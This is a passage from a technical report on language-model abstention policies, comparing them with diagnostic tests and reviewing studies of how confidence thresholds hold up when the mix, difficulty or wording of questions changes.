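Suppose a developer sets an abstention policy on a benchmark where 80% of the questions are easy and 20% are hard. Without abstention, the model would get 5% of the easy questions and 40% of the hard ones wrong. On easy questions, the policy withholds 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. On hard questions, it withholds 50% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 benchmark questions, the model would get 120 wrong without abstention. Under the policy, it answers 48 of those, along with 818 questions that it gets right, so selective error is 48 out of 866, or 5.5%.

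The policy then goes into use in a domain where 40% of the questions are easy and 60% are hard. It treats each kind of question as before. Out of 1,000 questions, the model would now get 260 wrong if it answered them all. With the policy, it gives 124 wrong answers and 649 right ones, so selective error is 16.0%, almost three times the benchmark figure.

A developer who knew that the base error rate would rise from 12% to 26% could put the new rate into the formula with the benchmark's sensitivity and specificity. The formula would then predict a selective error of 13.1%. The higher base error rate accounts for most of the increase in selective error, but the prediction is about three points too low because sensitivity also fell from 60% to 52% and specificity from 93% to 88%.

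The result changes if the policy is better at catching errors on hard questions. Suppose it catches 50% of errors on easy questions and 80% on hard ones, with everything else as before.

| | Better at catching easy errors: benchmark | New domain | Better at catching hard errors: benchmark | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | 12% | 26% | 12% | 26% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 52% | 70% | 78% |
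| Specificity | 93% | 88% | 93% | 88% |
| Coverage | 86.6% | 77.3% | 85.4% | 70.7% |
| Selective error | 5.5% | 16.0% | 4.2% | 8.2% |
| Selective error predicted from the base error rate alone | – | 13.1% | – | 10.2% |

Sensitivity now rises in the new domain, but selective error still nearly doubles because there are more than twice as many errors to catch. The prediction from the base error rate is too high, so a developer who relied on it would have been more cautious than necessary.

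### Which pattern to expect

The policy that is better at catching hard errors behaves like clinical tests, whose sensitivity usually rises and specificity falls as disease becomes more common. In the bell-curve simulation by Usher-Smith and colleagues, the negative likelihood ratio also falls as prevalence rises. Elie and Coste found the same pattern for the smear test, which had a lower negative likelihood ratio at the referral clinic than at routine screening. If abstention followed this pattern, updating the base error rate would be a safe correction when moving from an easy benchmark to a hard domain. Under the opposite pattern, the same correction would give false reassurance.

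A diagnostic test is more sensitive in sicker populations because severe disease is easier to detect, and severe errors in a model's answers can be easier to detect too. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) graded factual errors by severity and tested how well statistics computed from a model's internal activity could detect them. All the statistics did better on more severe errors. For the most severe ones, the best AUC was 0.92 in math, 0.75 in history and 0.65 in counting. If a hard domain mainly produces blatant errors, an abstention policy should catch a larger share of them.

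But many errors are likely to look like correct answers if, as Kalai and colleagues argue, pretrained language models produce falsehoods where they cannot distinguish incorrect statements from facts. A confidence score from the same model would tend to miss those errors. Errors from guessing under uncertainty should be easier to catch, since the model has some signal of its uncertainty.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated self-consistent errors from inconsistent ones. They had models answer each question once in the usual way and then 15 more times with some randomness. They called a wrong answer self-consistent if all 15 samples had the same meaning as the original answer. They then tested four kinds of error detector on sets with the same number of wrong answers, which were either all self-consistent or all inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B on science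 questions, a detector based on the variety of the sampled answers had an AUC of 0.88 for inconsistent errors and 0.46, slightly worse than chance, for self-consistent ones.

That collapse is true almost by definition, since the researchers picked errors whose samples did not vary. The other detectors are better evidence. For the same model and questions, the AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.63 for the answer's probability and from 0.92 to 0.79 for a detector trained on the model's internal activity. As models got larger, inconsistent errors became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. A stronger model may therefore make fewer errors, with a larger share of them hard to catch.

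Uncertainty doesn't always indicate missing knowledge. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that models sometimes gave wrong answers with high certainty even though they knew the right one.

None of this establishes that harder domains have a larger share of confident errors. *HalluScan* (2026) compared detectors in three domains and found that their average AUC did not consistently rise or fall with the hallucination rate. The average AUC was 0.66 for commonsense questions (2.5% of answers hallucinated), 0.55 for open-domain questions (74%), and 0.60 for scientific questions (93%). The clinical regularity is therefore a poor guide to whether abstention will rise or fall. A developer has to measure sensitivity in the new domain, or at least calculate selective error for both patterns.

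### What can stay fixed when errors become more common

The worked example used two kinds of question, but a policy normally acts on a continuous confidence score. Two natural assumptions about how that score behaves when the base error rate changes have opposite consequences.

One assumption is that right answers have the same distribution of scores in every domain, and so do wrong answers. A fixed threshold then has the same sensitivity and specificity everywhere, and the developer only has to update the base error rate. But when that rate changes, a score no longer matches the chance that the answer is right, and the new chance has to be calculated. Suppose a model gets 80% of its answers right, and answers with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. The overall odds of being right are 4 to 1 and the odds at that score are 9 to 1, so the score multiplies the odds by 2.25. In a domain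 where the model gets only 50% right, the overall odds are 1 to 1. An answer with the same score then has odds of 2.25 to 1, or a 69% chance of being right.

The other assumption is that an answer with a given score is as likely to be right in the new domain as on the benchmark, so the base error rate rises only because more questions get low scores. A calibrated model stays calibrated, but its sensitivity and specificity have to change. Suppose a calibrated model gives every answer a score of either 90% or 50%, and the policy withholds those at 50%. If 80% of answers score 90%, the base error rate is 18%, sensitivity is 56% and specificity is 88%. If only 40% do, the base error rate is 34%, sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 55%. Selective error is 10% in both cases.

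The two assumptions cannot both hold when the base error rate changes, unless the score perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score distributions for right and wrong answers stay fixed, a change in the overall odds of error multiplies the odds of error at every score by the same factor.

van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, links the choice between them to the direction of cause and effect. A disease causes its symptoms. If a hospital sees more heart attacks than a general practitioner does, but heart attacks look the same in both places, then discrimination stays stable and calibration doesn't. A prognosis runs the other way, from a patient's present characteristics to a later outcome. If the hospital's patients are older but people with the same characteristics face the same risk everywhere, calibration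 stays stable and discrimination doesn't.

Under the second assumption, discrimination can change even if the average risk doesn't. In van Amsterdam's simulation of prognosis, patients seen by the general practitioner and by the hospital have the same average risk of one in three, but individual risks vary less in the hospital. The simulation's settings imply an AUC of about 0.65 for the practitioner and 0.61 for the hospital. Choosing which questions to answer would likewise be harder in a domain where every question is moderately uncertain.

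Van Amsterdam also looked for the predicted difference in published heart-disease models and found that discrimination varied more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The comparison is weak because only 16 of the 1,170 validation studies concerned diagnostic models. Diagnosis also fits the theory less well than this result suggests, since the clinical studies of the spectrum effect show that sick people present differently in different settings.

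Abstention probably fits neither case exactly, because the topic and difficulty of a question affect both the model's confidence and its chance of being right. Van Amsterdam describes this structure with the example of yellow fingers and lung cancer, which are both caused by smoking. When a common cause changes between settings, neither discrimination nor calibration is guaranteed to stay the same. Both changed in the example with easy and hard questions, where sensitivity, specificity and the chance that a released answer was wrong all differed between the two.

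Developers can test the assumptions by measuring discrimination and calibration on two different sets of questions. If neither measure changes, van Amsterdam argues, the two sets were not meaningfully different, so the result provides little evidence about other domains. A change in one measure but not the other is more reassuring.

### A limit on selective error

The best argument for moving a policy to a new domain relies on the second assumption. In Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, selective error is the average chance of error over the questions that the policy accepts. If each score keeps its chance of being right, and higher scores are at least as reliable as lower ones, then no accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than one exactly at the threshold. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so

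selective error ≤ chance of error at the threshold.

If a model's confidence score is calibrated and it answers only when the score is at least 90%, at most 10% of its answers will be wrong on average, whatever the mix of questions. This limit would hold even if harder questions raised the base error rate from 10% to 60%, because the model would abstain more often. A threshold based on how much harm an error would do gives the same protection, since it also sets a minimum chance of being right for each answer.

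A policy set to an average error budget can exceed that budget in a harder domain, even if each confidence score still corresponds to the same chance of being right. Suppose the budget is 10%, and the developer lowers the threshold until the policy gives 1,000 answers on the benchmark. Of these, 700 have a 98% chance of being right and 300 have a 75% chance. The expected number of errors is 14 plus 75, for a selective error of 8.9%. In a harder domain, the mix might be 300 of the reliable answers and 700 of the doubtful ones. The expected number of errors is then 6 plus 175, for a selective error of 18.1%. The threshold still limits selective error, but only to 25%, the chance of error at the threshold. The developer met the 10% budget by averaging doubtful answers with very reliable ones, and the harder domain has fewer reliable ones.

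Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Available Guardrails* that a policy that is safe on average may also be unsafe for a particular group of patients. When they increased the share of out-of-scope requests sent to a routing system to 30%, the proportion of its released outputs that were correct fell to 75.3%, against a usual target of 90%.

A developer who wants protection against any mix therefore has to apply the 10% limit at the threshold itself. In the example, this means withholding the 300 doubtful answers, which lowers selective error on the benchmark to 2%. The developer also has to estimate the error rate among answers close to the threshold, where there may be few graded examples.

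The limit does not constrain coverage, so a policy could meet it by declining almost everything. Liu and colleagues studied policies that must also answer a minimum share of questions. When they applied a policy from SQuAD, a reading benchmark built on Wikipedia, to news articles, their method could not certify that any threshold met both requirements, so it approved none.

The limit also assumes that each score keeps its chance of error across domains. Statisticians often assume covariate shift, where the mix of questions changes but each question keeps its chance of error. That does not guarantee the same for each score, because very different questions can get the same score. If a score of 90% covers trivia answers that are right 98% of the time and drug-interaction answers that are right 70% of the time, the accuracy at that score depends on the mix of the two. For the limit to transfer,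 the score has to reflect everything about the question that affects the chance of being right, or at least everything that differs between the domains.

### Answers that nobody checks

Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires grading the answers the model withheld, which nobody sees in ordinary use. Medicine has a similar problem, called verification bias, when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test was positive. They then miss many of the sick people who tested negative, which makes sensitivity look too high. Elie and Coste avoided this because every woman in their data had a colposcopy. With abstention, the unverified cases are usually the positive ones, where the model withheld its answer.

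The benchmark in the first worked example shows how much an operator misses by grading only the answered questions. Suppose the operator has logs of 1,000 questions with 866 answers, grades all the answers, and finds 48 errors, a selective error of 5.5%. If the model had answered the other 134 questions, it might have gotten all of them wrong, or none. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 0% to 74%, specificity from 86% to 100%, and the base error rate from 4.8% to 18.2%. The logs cannot narrow these ranges. The operator knows how the policy performs now but lacks the figures needed to predict how it would perform elsewhere.

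Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, treat abstentions as missing data and ask how well a classifier would have done if it had not been allowed to abstain. If it always abstains on certain inputs, this cannot be determined from its released predictions, because it could be arbitrarily bad on those inputs. The question can be answered if abstention is partly random, so that every input has some chance of getting a prediction, and if the test data are independent of the training data. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) considers missing grades together with a change of population, and shows how to estimate a model's average error in the new population under assumptions that include covariate shift.

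Developers often have the simpler option of grading the model's draft answers, though this takes more expert time. If the policy applies a threshold outside the model, there is already a draft answer to every question. A model trained to abstain may not produce a draft, in which case developers have to make it answer.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* reports an experiment that tested GPT-4o on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with and without the option to abstain. When it had to choose an answer, it got 63.7% right. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%. If its underlying answers were the same both times, it abstained on about 63% of the questions it would have got wrong, but also on 53% of those it would have got right, so about 60% of the answers it withheld would have been correct. Its selective error (the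 error rate on the questions it answered) was 31%, not much below the 36% error rate when it had to answer every question.

These figures are approximate because giving a model the option to abstain can change its underlying answer. GPT-4o's forced choice remained its preferred answer in only 82% of cases once it could abstain. This differs from a diagnostic test such as a dipstick, which does not change whether the patient has an infection.

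### The model as both test and patient

Whether a question would produce an error depends on the model as well as the question. Two models can have different base error rates on the same questions, and updating a model can change which questions it gets wrong. The update may also change the confidence score, in which case both the disease (the would-be errors) and the test (the confidence score) have changed.

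Even a single setting can affect discrimination, which is how well a model's confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Raising it from 0.1 to 2.0 increased AUC, a measure of discrimination, by 0.07 to 0.15 across three models and two sets of questions. If temperature only made a model more or less cautious, it would move the threshold without changing discrimination. Accuracy fell as discrimination improved, and the base version of Llama 3 went from answering 59.2% of trivia questions correctly to 33.6%.

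A shared source also makes the test's mistakes depend on the model's mistakes, because a false belief can produce both a wrong answer and high confidence in it. Tan and colleagues found that a second model helps. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Adding a detector trained on another model's internal activity raised the AUC for Llama 3.1 8B's self-consistent errors on science questions from 0.79 to 0.87. Using a second model makes abstention more like an ordinary diagnostic test, although models trained on similar text may still share some false beliefs.

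### Two meanings of "should abstain"

Studies differ on whether an abstention policy should detect errors the model would make or features of the task that call for abstention. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses the model's errors for its confidence-based baselines. It marks each answer as right or wrong and chooses the threshold that minimizes a combination of needless abstentions and missed errors. The grading instructions in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) call for abstention when a question has no answer or cannot be answered directly. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also define the condition by the task in *AgentAbstain*. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks for AI agents, in which a single change, such as a missing detail or a conflict in the records, makes it wrong to go ahead.

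Both definitions produce figures that look like sensitivity and specificity, but the figures measure different things. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) reports that models abstained on 85.1% of questions labeled "Unknown" and on 34.5% of answerable ones. As a test for questions labeled "Unknown", abstention therefore has a sensitivity of 85.1% and a specificity of 65.5%. As a test for would-be errors, the 65.5% can't be interpreted without knowing how many of the answerable questions the models would have got wrong, because some of the abstentions on those questions may have been sensible.

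Unanswerable questions can still fit the diagnostic comparison, because a model that would give a definite answer to one would be making an error. But this kind of error differs from one caused by a false belief. If a dosing question omits the dog's weight, the omission is visible in the question itself, whereas a false belief about a drug may leave no sign. A benchmark made up mostly of unanswerable questions could therefore give a high sensitivity that doesn't carry over to a clinic where most questions have answers.

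Studies can grade claims that a question is unanswerable separately from other abstentions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) uses a grader that gives each its own label. The prompt can still make the two harder to distinguish. In the GPT-4o experiment, the prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. That warning may have caused some of the unnecessary abstentions.

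### Instructions that move the threshold

A laboratory can fix the cutoff of a blood test, but when a model decides whether to answer, its threshold can depend on how the request is phrased. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on questions with short answers. The prompt told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below 75%. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without the line, some models declined a question at a lower threshold and then answered it at a higher one, which cannot happen if a model compares a fixed confidence with the stated threshold.

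Larger models can respond to a threshold stated in their instructions, though not reliably. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Of 20 rewordings with the same meaning, 13 made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time at a threshold of 100%. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), telling models to use their stated confidence to avoid penalties for wrong answers barely changed how often they abstained.

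Earlier turns in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) included cases where the evidence was neutral about the claim. In those cases, a confident earlier statement by the assistant lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 percentage points, while an insistent user raised the rate for gpt-oss, an open OpenAI model, by 41.3 points. The insistent user also asked the model to confirm a claim, so part of that increase may come from the request rather than the pressure.

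Moving a threshold differs from a spectrum effect because it trades sensitivity for specificity without changing discrimination, the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this separation with prompts that pushed models toward one judgment or another. The prompts mainly moved the threshold, but in 28 of 72 comparisons they also detectably changed discrimination. The paper concludes that the threshold depends on both the model and the prompt.

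A single accuracy figure can hide where a model's threshold lies. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe two models deciding whether to use a tool, with accuracies of 65% and 64% when averaged over cases where they should and should not use it. One rarely used the tool even when it should have, while the other used it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't have. Dong and colleagues add that a threshold estimated from ordinary right-or-wrong labels depends on the benchmark's mix of examples, so estimates from different benchmarks are not comparable. If a hospital rewrites the developer's system prompt and uses the model on its own questions, a change in abstention could therefore come from the new prompt, the new questions or both. To separate them, the hospital would have to run the developer's test questions with the new prompt.

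## What happens to a fixed threshold when the questions change

A developer who sets a threshold on one collection of questions and keeps it for another assumes that a given score will still correspond to the same chance of being right. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) tested that assumption for reading comprehension in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained BERT, a small language model of the period, to answer questions by selecting a phrase from a passage. The training questions came only from SQuAD, a reading benchmark based on Wikipedia. They then tested the model on an equal mix of new SQuAD questions and questions from one of five other collections, which drew on news articles, web snippets and other sources.

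BERT got 81% of the SQuAD questions right, 40% to 48% in four of the five other collections, and 18% in the fifth. Its probabilities were lower on the unfamiliar questions, but not by enough to match the drop in accuracy. Answers with a probability of 0.6 were right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and about 45% of the time elsewhere. If half of the answers with that probability came from SQuAD and half from the other collections, 62.5% of them would be right. If four fifths came from the other collections, 52% would be. The limit on selective error described earlier requires the chance of error at each score to stay the same, but here it depended on where the question came from.

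Kamath and colleagues then trained a second, much simpler model to predict BERT's errors from the length of the passage, the length of the answer and BERT's five highest probabilities. Half of its training examples came from SQuAD and half from another collection that was not used in the test. When the threshold was set so that 80% of the answers given were correct, this predictor answered 56% of the questions, compared with 48% for BERT's raw probabilities. A perfect ranking would have answered 75%. A predictor trained on SQuAD alone reached 54%, so most of the gain did not depend on the unfamiliar examples. The advantage nearly vanished when all the test questions came from a single collection, whether SQuAD or an unfamiliar one. BERT's probabilities ranked answers reasonably well within one collection but were unreliable when the same threshold was applied to two.

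These figures compare rankings. Kamath and colleagues found the 80% point using the test mixture, and a developer with no graded answers from the new domain cannot do that. In the second half of 2026, three groups of researchers tested what happens when the threshold stays fixed.

### More questions that the system should decline

Priye and colleagues changed the base rate of out-of-scope requests. Their system assigns each customer request to one of 150 intents and releases the result only if its confidence is high enough. Requests that fit none of the 150 are out of scope, so any intent the system assigns to them is wrong. In the ordinary evaluation data, 6.25% of requests were out of scope. Raising that share to 30% produced the failure mentioned earlier, a selective error of 24.7% against a target of 10%. The odds that a request was out of scope had risen more than sixfold, from 1:15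 to 3:7, and the fixed threshold could not adjust for the change.

This kind of shift can be corrected because only the share of out-of-scope requests changed, while both the out-of-scope and the other requests looked the same as before. A developer who knows the new share can count each out-of-scope example in the calibration data 4.8 times and each other example about 0.75 times, then set the threshold again on the weighted data. Priye and colleagues got the same effect by sampling the calibration examples in the right proportions. Selective error fell to 6.5%, and coverage fell to 45.5%.

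The system should decline 30% of the requests anyway, so that coverage means it still handled roughly 61% of the in-scope requests correctly. The average also includes runs in which no threshold passed the certification test and the system answered nothing. Sampling may have reduced coverage further. Raising the out-of-scope share from 6.25% to 30% within a fixed pool means discarding about five of every six in-scope requests, and a smaller sample makes a certificate harder to obtain.

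An operator seldom knows the new share exactly. When the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier trained to tell old traffic from new, coverage was 68.7%, but selective error was 13.3%, above the target. Like Dr B's correction for local prevalence, reweighting assumes that the kind of out-of-scope requests hasn't changed.

### More hard questions

Salem and colleagues changed the difficulty of the questions but kept their subject and format. They used 1,172 multiple-choice science questions from standardized school tests and three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The threshold was meant to keep selective error within 10%, with 95% confidence. They repeated each experiment 500 times, each time randomly splitting the questions into one half for setting the threshold and one for testing it.

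The version with a shift used equal thirds of easy, medium and hard questions to set the threshold, then a mixture that was half hard, a third medium and a sixth easy to test it. The table gives the share of trials in which selective error exceeded 10%.

| Model | No shift | Shift, difficulty from the model's own confidence | Shift, difficulty from another model's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 31% |
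| Llama 3.1 8B | 9% | 32% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 15% | 39% |

Even when the questions did not shift, the error rate exceeded the 10% budget more often than the 5% of the time that the guarantee allows. Part of that excess is probably due to chance in the test half, because a policy whose true error rate is just under 10% will sometimes have a measured rate above 10% on a few hundred questions.

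After the shift, Qwen exceeded the limit in 47% of trials because its average selective error had risen from 7.0% to 9.9%. With the average that close to the limit, about half of the trials land above it. Judging by the spread that Salem and colleagues report, a typical violation would have been an error rate of about 12%, modestly above the promised 10%.

The researchers first counted a question as hard if the model's confidence in its answer was in the lowest third. Under this definition, increasing the share of hard questions changes how many answers get each confidence score, but not the chance that an answer with a given score is right. So the experiment tests the case from the previous section, in which a policy set to an average error budget can exceed that budget even though the scores remain calibrated.

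Defining difficulty by the same confidence score that the threshold uses could also have biased the result, so Salem and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different model's confidence. Qwen's violations fell from 47% to 31% of trials, so using its own score had exaggerated the problem. Gemma's rose from 15% to 39%. Gemma answered only 29% of the questions even before the shift, so adding questions with low Gemma scores mostly added abstentions. Adding questions on which another model has low confidence can also add wrong answers that Gemma scores highly, which a threshold does not filter out.

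Setting a separate threshold for each level of difficulty reduced violations to zero for Qwen and Llama, and to 11% for Gemma, when difficulty was based on the model's own score. A further test by Salem and colleagues suggests that most of the extra safety came from answering fewer questions. They compared their full method, which sets thresholds for groups and falls back on a broader threshold when a group's own does not admit a question, with a single threshold adjusted to answer exactly as many questions. For Qwen under the shift, both answered 35% of the questions, and both exceeded the budget in the worst group in 1% of trials. With the original single threshold, which answered more questions, some group exceeded the budget in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and on whether there was a shift. The group method is still useful for finding out how strict to be, since the matched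 threshold's coverage was taken from the group method's results.

### Why an easy benchmark is the riskier one

Salem and colleagues also tested the extreme case, setting thresholds only on easy questions and using them only on hard ones, and the reverse. The two directions fail differently because the procedure picks the lowest threshold that keeps selective error safely under 10%. On the easy questions, answering everything gave an error rate of 0.8%, so even the lowest threshold passed. That threshold sits at the bottom of the range of scores that easy questions produce. Because the easy questions contain almost no errors, a developer can learn little from them about how risky such a score is on other questions.

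On the hard questions, the models made so many errors that the procedure could not certify any threshold, so the resulting policy declined every question. The policy kept declining when it was applied to easy questions, even though the model would have answered more than 99% of them correctly.

When the model's own confidence defined difficulty, the easy threshold also declined every hard question, but only because every hard question scored lower than every easy one. When another model defined difficulty, the easy threshold let some hard questions through, and 23.3% of Qwen's answers to them were wrong, more than twice the agreed error rate. An operator will notice at once if a policy never answers, but an error rate this high is hard to notice unless someone grades the answers.

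The transfers between whole benchmarks partly fit this pattern. MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each, is much harder for these models than the school science questions. Llama answered 29% of the science questions with a threshold set on MMLU-Pro, compared with 70% when the threshold was set on 500 of the science questions. Qwen and Gemma answered none in the transfer from MMLU-Pro, because they got more than 56% of MMLU-Pro wrong and no threshold there could meet the budget.

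A second transfer, from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries, to TriviaQA, also gave zero coverage. Salem and colleagues attribute this to differences between the two collections. But coverage was zero even with 500 TriviaQA questions available for setting the threshold, so the likelier explanation is that the models made too many errors on TriviaQA for any threshold to pass. If so, the result is weak evidence about transfer.

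### A changed relation between confidence and correctness

Suppose a new guideline reverses the advice on combining two drugs. Doctors ask the same questions as before, and a model trained on older text gives the same answers with the same scores. Some answers that used to be right are now wrong, so the base error rate has gone up.

Reweighting cannot help here because it only compares how common each kind of question is in the old and new data. If the questions have not changed, every weight equals 1 and the threshold does not move. Siahkali and colleagues reach a related conclusion for image classifiers in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026). They conclude that reweighting by the inputs is not generally enough when the link between images and labels may change.

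Priye and colleagues created such a shift by turning a set fraction of their router's confident, correct outputs into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. With 5% of these outputs changed, resetting the threshold on newly labeled requests brought selective error back to 8.7%, with coverage at 51.7%, about half its previous level. At 10%, no run could certify any threshold, because when one in ten of the most confident outputs is wrong, no confidence level is safe for a 10% error budget.

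Fresh labels work only if someone knows they are needed. Priye and colleagues ran a monitor that labeled 5% of the traffic and checked for a shift at 40 points. When 2.5% of outputs were altered, it detected 11.3% of the shifts within 2,000 probes, which probably means it raised an alarm in about one run in nine. Small changes in an error rate take many graded answers to detect. Among 400 graded answers, a true error rate of 7.5% produces 30 errors, give or take about five, and a rate of 10% produces 40, give or take six. A monitor that checks repeatedly also needs stronger evidence at each check before raising an alarm, or chance will eventually trigger a false alarm.

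This experiment is artificial because the researchers spoiled only confident outputs, which a threshold does not withhold. A real change in the facts might also affect answers the model was already uncertain about, and the policy would withhold some of those.

Rewording a prompt can also change the relation, even when the facts stay the same. Salem and colleagues set a threshold using an ordinary prompt with a few worked examples, then switched to one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each cell of the table gives selective error, then coverage.

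| Model | Original prompt | Reasoning prompt, old threshold | Reasoning prompt, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.3%, 86.9% | 20.3%, 67.4% | 6.7%, 36.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7%, 72.9% | 4.3%, 52.5% | 7.5%, 64.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.3%, 52.1% | 4.8%, 35.4% | 7.1%, 46.0% |

Out of 1,000 questions, Qwen originally answered 869 and got 63 of those wrong. With the reasoning prompt and the same threshold, it answered 674 and got 137 wrong. Salem and colleagues attribute this to reasoning spreading Qwen's probability more thinly over the options. That would explain the lower coverage, but on its own it should also have reduced the errors, because the threshold would have withheld the weakest answers. An answer with the same score must therefore have been less likely to be right than before.

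The old threshold became too strict for Llama and Gemma, which answered fewer questions and made fewer errors. A new threshold recovered most of the lost coverage. A third prompt, in formal academic language, changed little for Qwen and Gemma but brought Llama's selective error to 9.9%, just within the budget. A hospital that rewrites a prompt therefore cannot tell in advance whether the old threshold will be too loose or too strict, even if it knows how the same wording affected another model.

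### The same threshold in nine environments

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes. Its models choose from a numbered list of options, as software might when it routes a support ticket. The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging the sentiment of film reviews, answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, and answering science exam questions. They set thresholds for a selective error of 10% on those tasks together with two others that stood in for unfamiliar material.

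Three of the nine test environments were new domains: banking requests with 77 possible intents, financial tweets with 20 possible topics, and MMLU, a set of exam questions whose subjects include law and medicine. Two more used the news task with some topics far more common than others. In the sixth, half of the customer requests fitted none of the listed intents, and "none of the above" was an option. The last three kept familiar questions but changed the answer options by rotating them, rewording them, or adding a near-duplicate of one. Each model had three training runs, which made 27 tests per model.

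Saeed and colleagues compared two confidence scores. One was the highest probability the model gave to any option. The other came from a small model trained to predict errors from that probability, the gap between the top two options, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. The table gives the number of tests over the 10% budget, then average coverage.

| Score and threshold | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
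|---|---|---|
| Highest probability, one threshold from all calibration data | 15 of 27, 43% | 5 of 27, 56% |
| Error predictor, one threshold from all calibration data | 5 of 27, 38% | 3 of 27, 56% |
| Error predictor, stricter of two separate thresholds | 3 of 27, 35% | 2 of 27, 52% |

The two scores were almost equally good at ranking answers within an environment. On the smaller model, the area under the curve of selective error against coverage, where lower is better, was 0.229 for the highest probability and 0.228 for the error predictor. On the larger model, the error predictor was slightly worse. Yet with the smaller model, a threshold on the highest probability exceeded its budget three times as often as one on the error predictor, which a benchmark result for discrimination would not have shown. Saeed and colleagues suggest that the number of options is the cause, since a top probability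 of 60% may mean something different among 77 intents than among four exam answers.

For the last row of the table, the researchers set one threshold on the four familiar tasks and another on the two stand-ins, and applied whichever was stricter. This worked best, but they noticed that only after seeing the results, and they present it as needing confirmation. They had expected more from measuring how far each question lay from the familiar ones and using the stricter threshold only for the distant ones, but that made almost no difference.

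Some of the error rates are low because the policy rarely answered. With the smaller model, even the most confident 5% of decisions about banking requests and financial tweets were wrong 30% to 60% of the time, so no threshold could have allowed many answers safely. A policy that declines every question in an environment still passes the test there, so a stricter target could look safer than it was. When Saeed and colleagues lowered the target error rate to 5% and set the threshold on the familiar tasks alone, the smaller model answered none of the shifted questions, and the larger one answered about 1%.

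MMLU was the most troubling case and the closest to the professional questions this report covers. Its four-option exam questions resemble the science questions used in calibration, and the models often got them wrong with high confidence. Saeed and colleagues simulated 50 streams in which 200 familiar questions were followed by 200 from MMLU. The larger model, using the error predictor, answered 66.5% of the MMLU questions and got 16.0% of those wrong. It went over budget in every stream. Switching to a stricter threshold after a monitor raised an alarm reduced the error to 12.5%, but 84% of the streams were still over budget. With the smaller model, the same switch cut the share of streams over budget from 98% to 44%, but coverage fell from 18% to 9%.

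The stricter threshold appeared to do harm in one environment, the customer requests with a "none of the above" option, where the share of the smaller model's streams over budget rose from 20% to 38%. Coverage had dropped to under 5%, or about nine answers in a stream of 200, so a single error was enough to exceed the 10% error budget. The increase therefore reflects the small number of answers more than the policy.

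Which monitor works depends on what has changed. When some news topics became much more common, monitors that watched the models' confidence or the text of the questions raised an alarm in at most 1% of streams, because each story looked ordinary on its own. A test that checked whether the models were choosing each answer about as often as usual caught 95% of these shifts on the smaller model and 99% on the larger, after about 36 stories. It needs no graded answers, but it raised false alarms in 6% and 10% of streams with no shift, respectively. The shift it caught was mostly harmless, since the models were no less accurate on news stories than on the familiar tasks as a whole. In the experiment where Priye and colleagues spoiled correct outputs, the same test would have found nothing, because neither the requests nor the predictions changed.

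It is uncertain how far these results apply to the strongest current models, because no model in these experiments on shift had more than 8 billion parameters. In the tests by Saeed and colleagues, violations with the simpler score fell from 15 of 27 with the smaller model to 5 of 27 with the larger one, but the larger size did not help enough on MMLU. Apart from the transfer from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the 2026 experiments described here used tasks with a fixed list of possible answers, unlike a doctor's open question. Such a list makes a model's probabilities easy to compute and compare. Several of the shifts were also artificial and changed one thing at a time. A move from trivia to a clinic would probably raise the base error rate, make the mix of questions harder and change what a score means all at once, so the separate effects measured here may add up or partly cancel out.

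Saeed and colleagues also removed the correct option from some questions, making them unanswerable in the sense used here. A good policy would decline all of them. With the error predictor and a single threshold, the smaller model declined 36% and the larger one only 17%, so the more capable model was more likely to pick a wrong option. Kamath and colleagues had found a similar problem in 2020. A threshold on BERT's confidence, tuned to a version of SQuAD that includes unanswerable questions, scored 53%, while declining every question would have scored 49%. Training BERT on such questions made it no better at ranking its answers to answerable questions.

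## Abstention trained into the model

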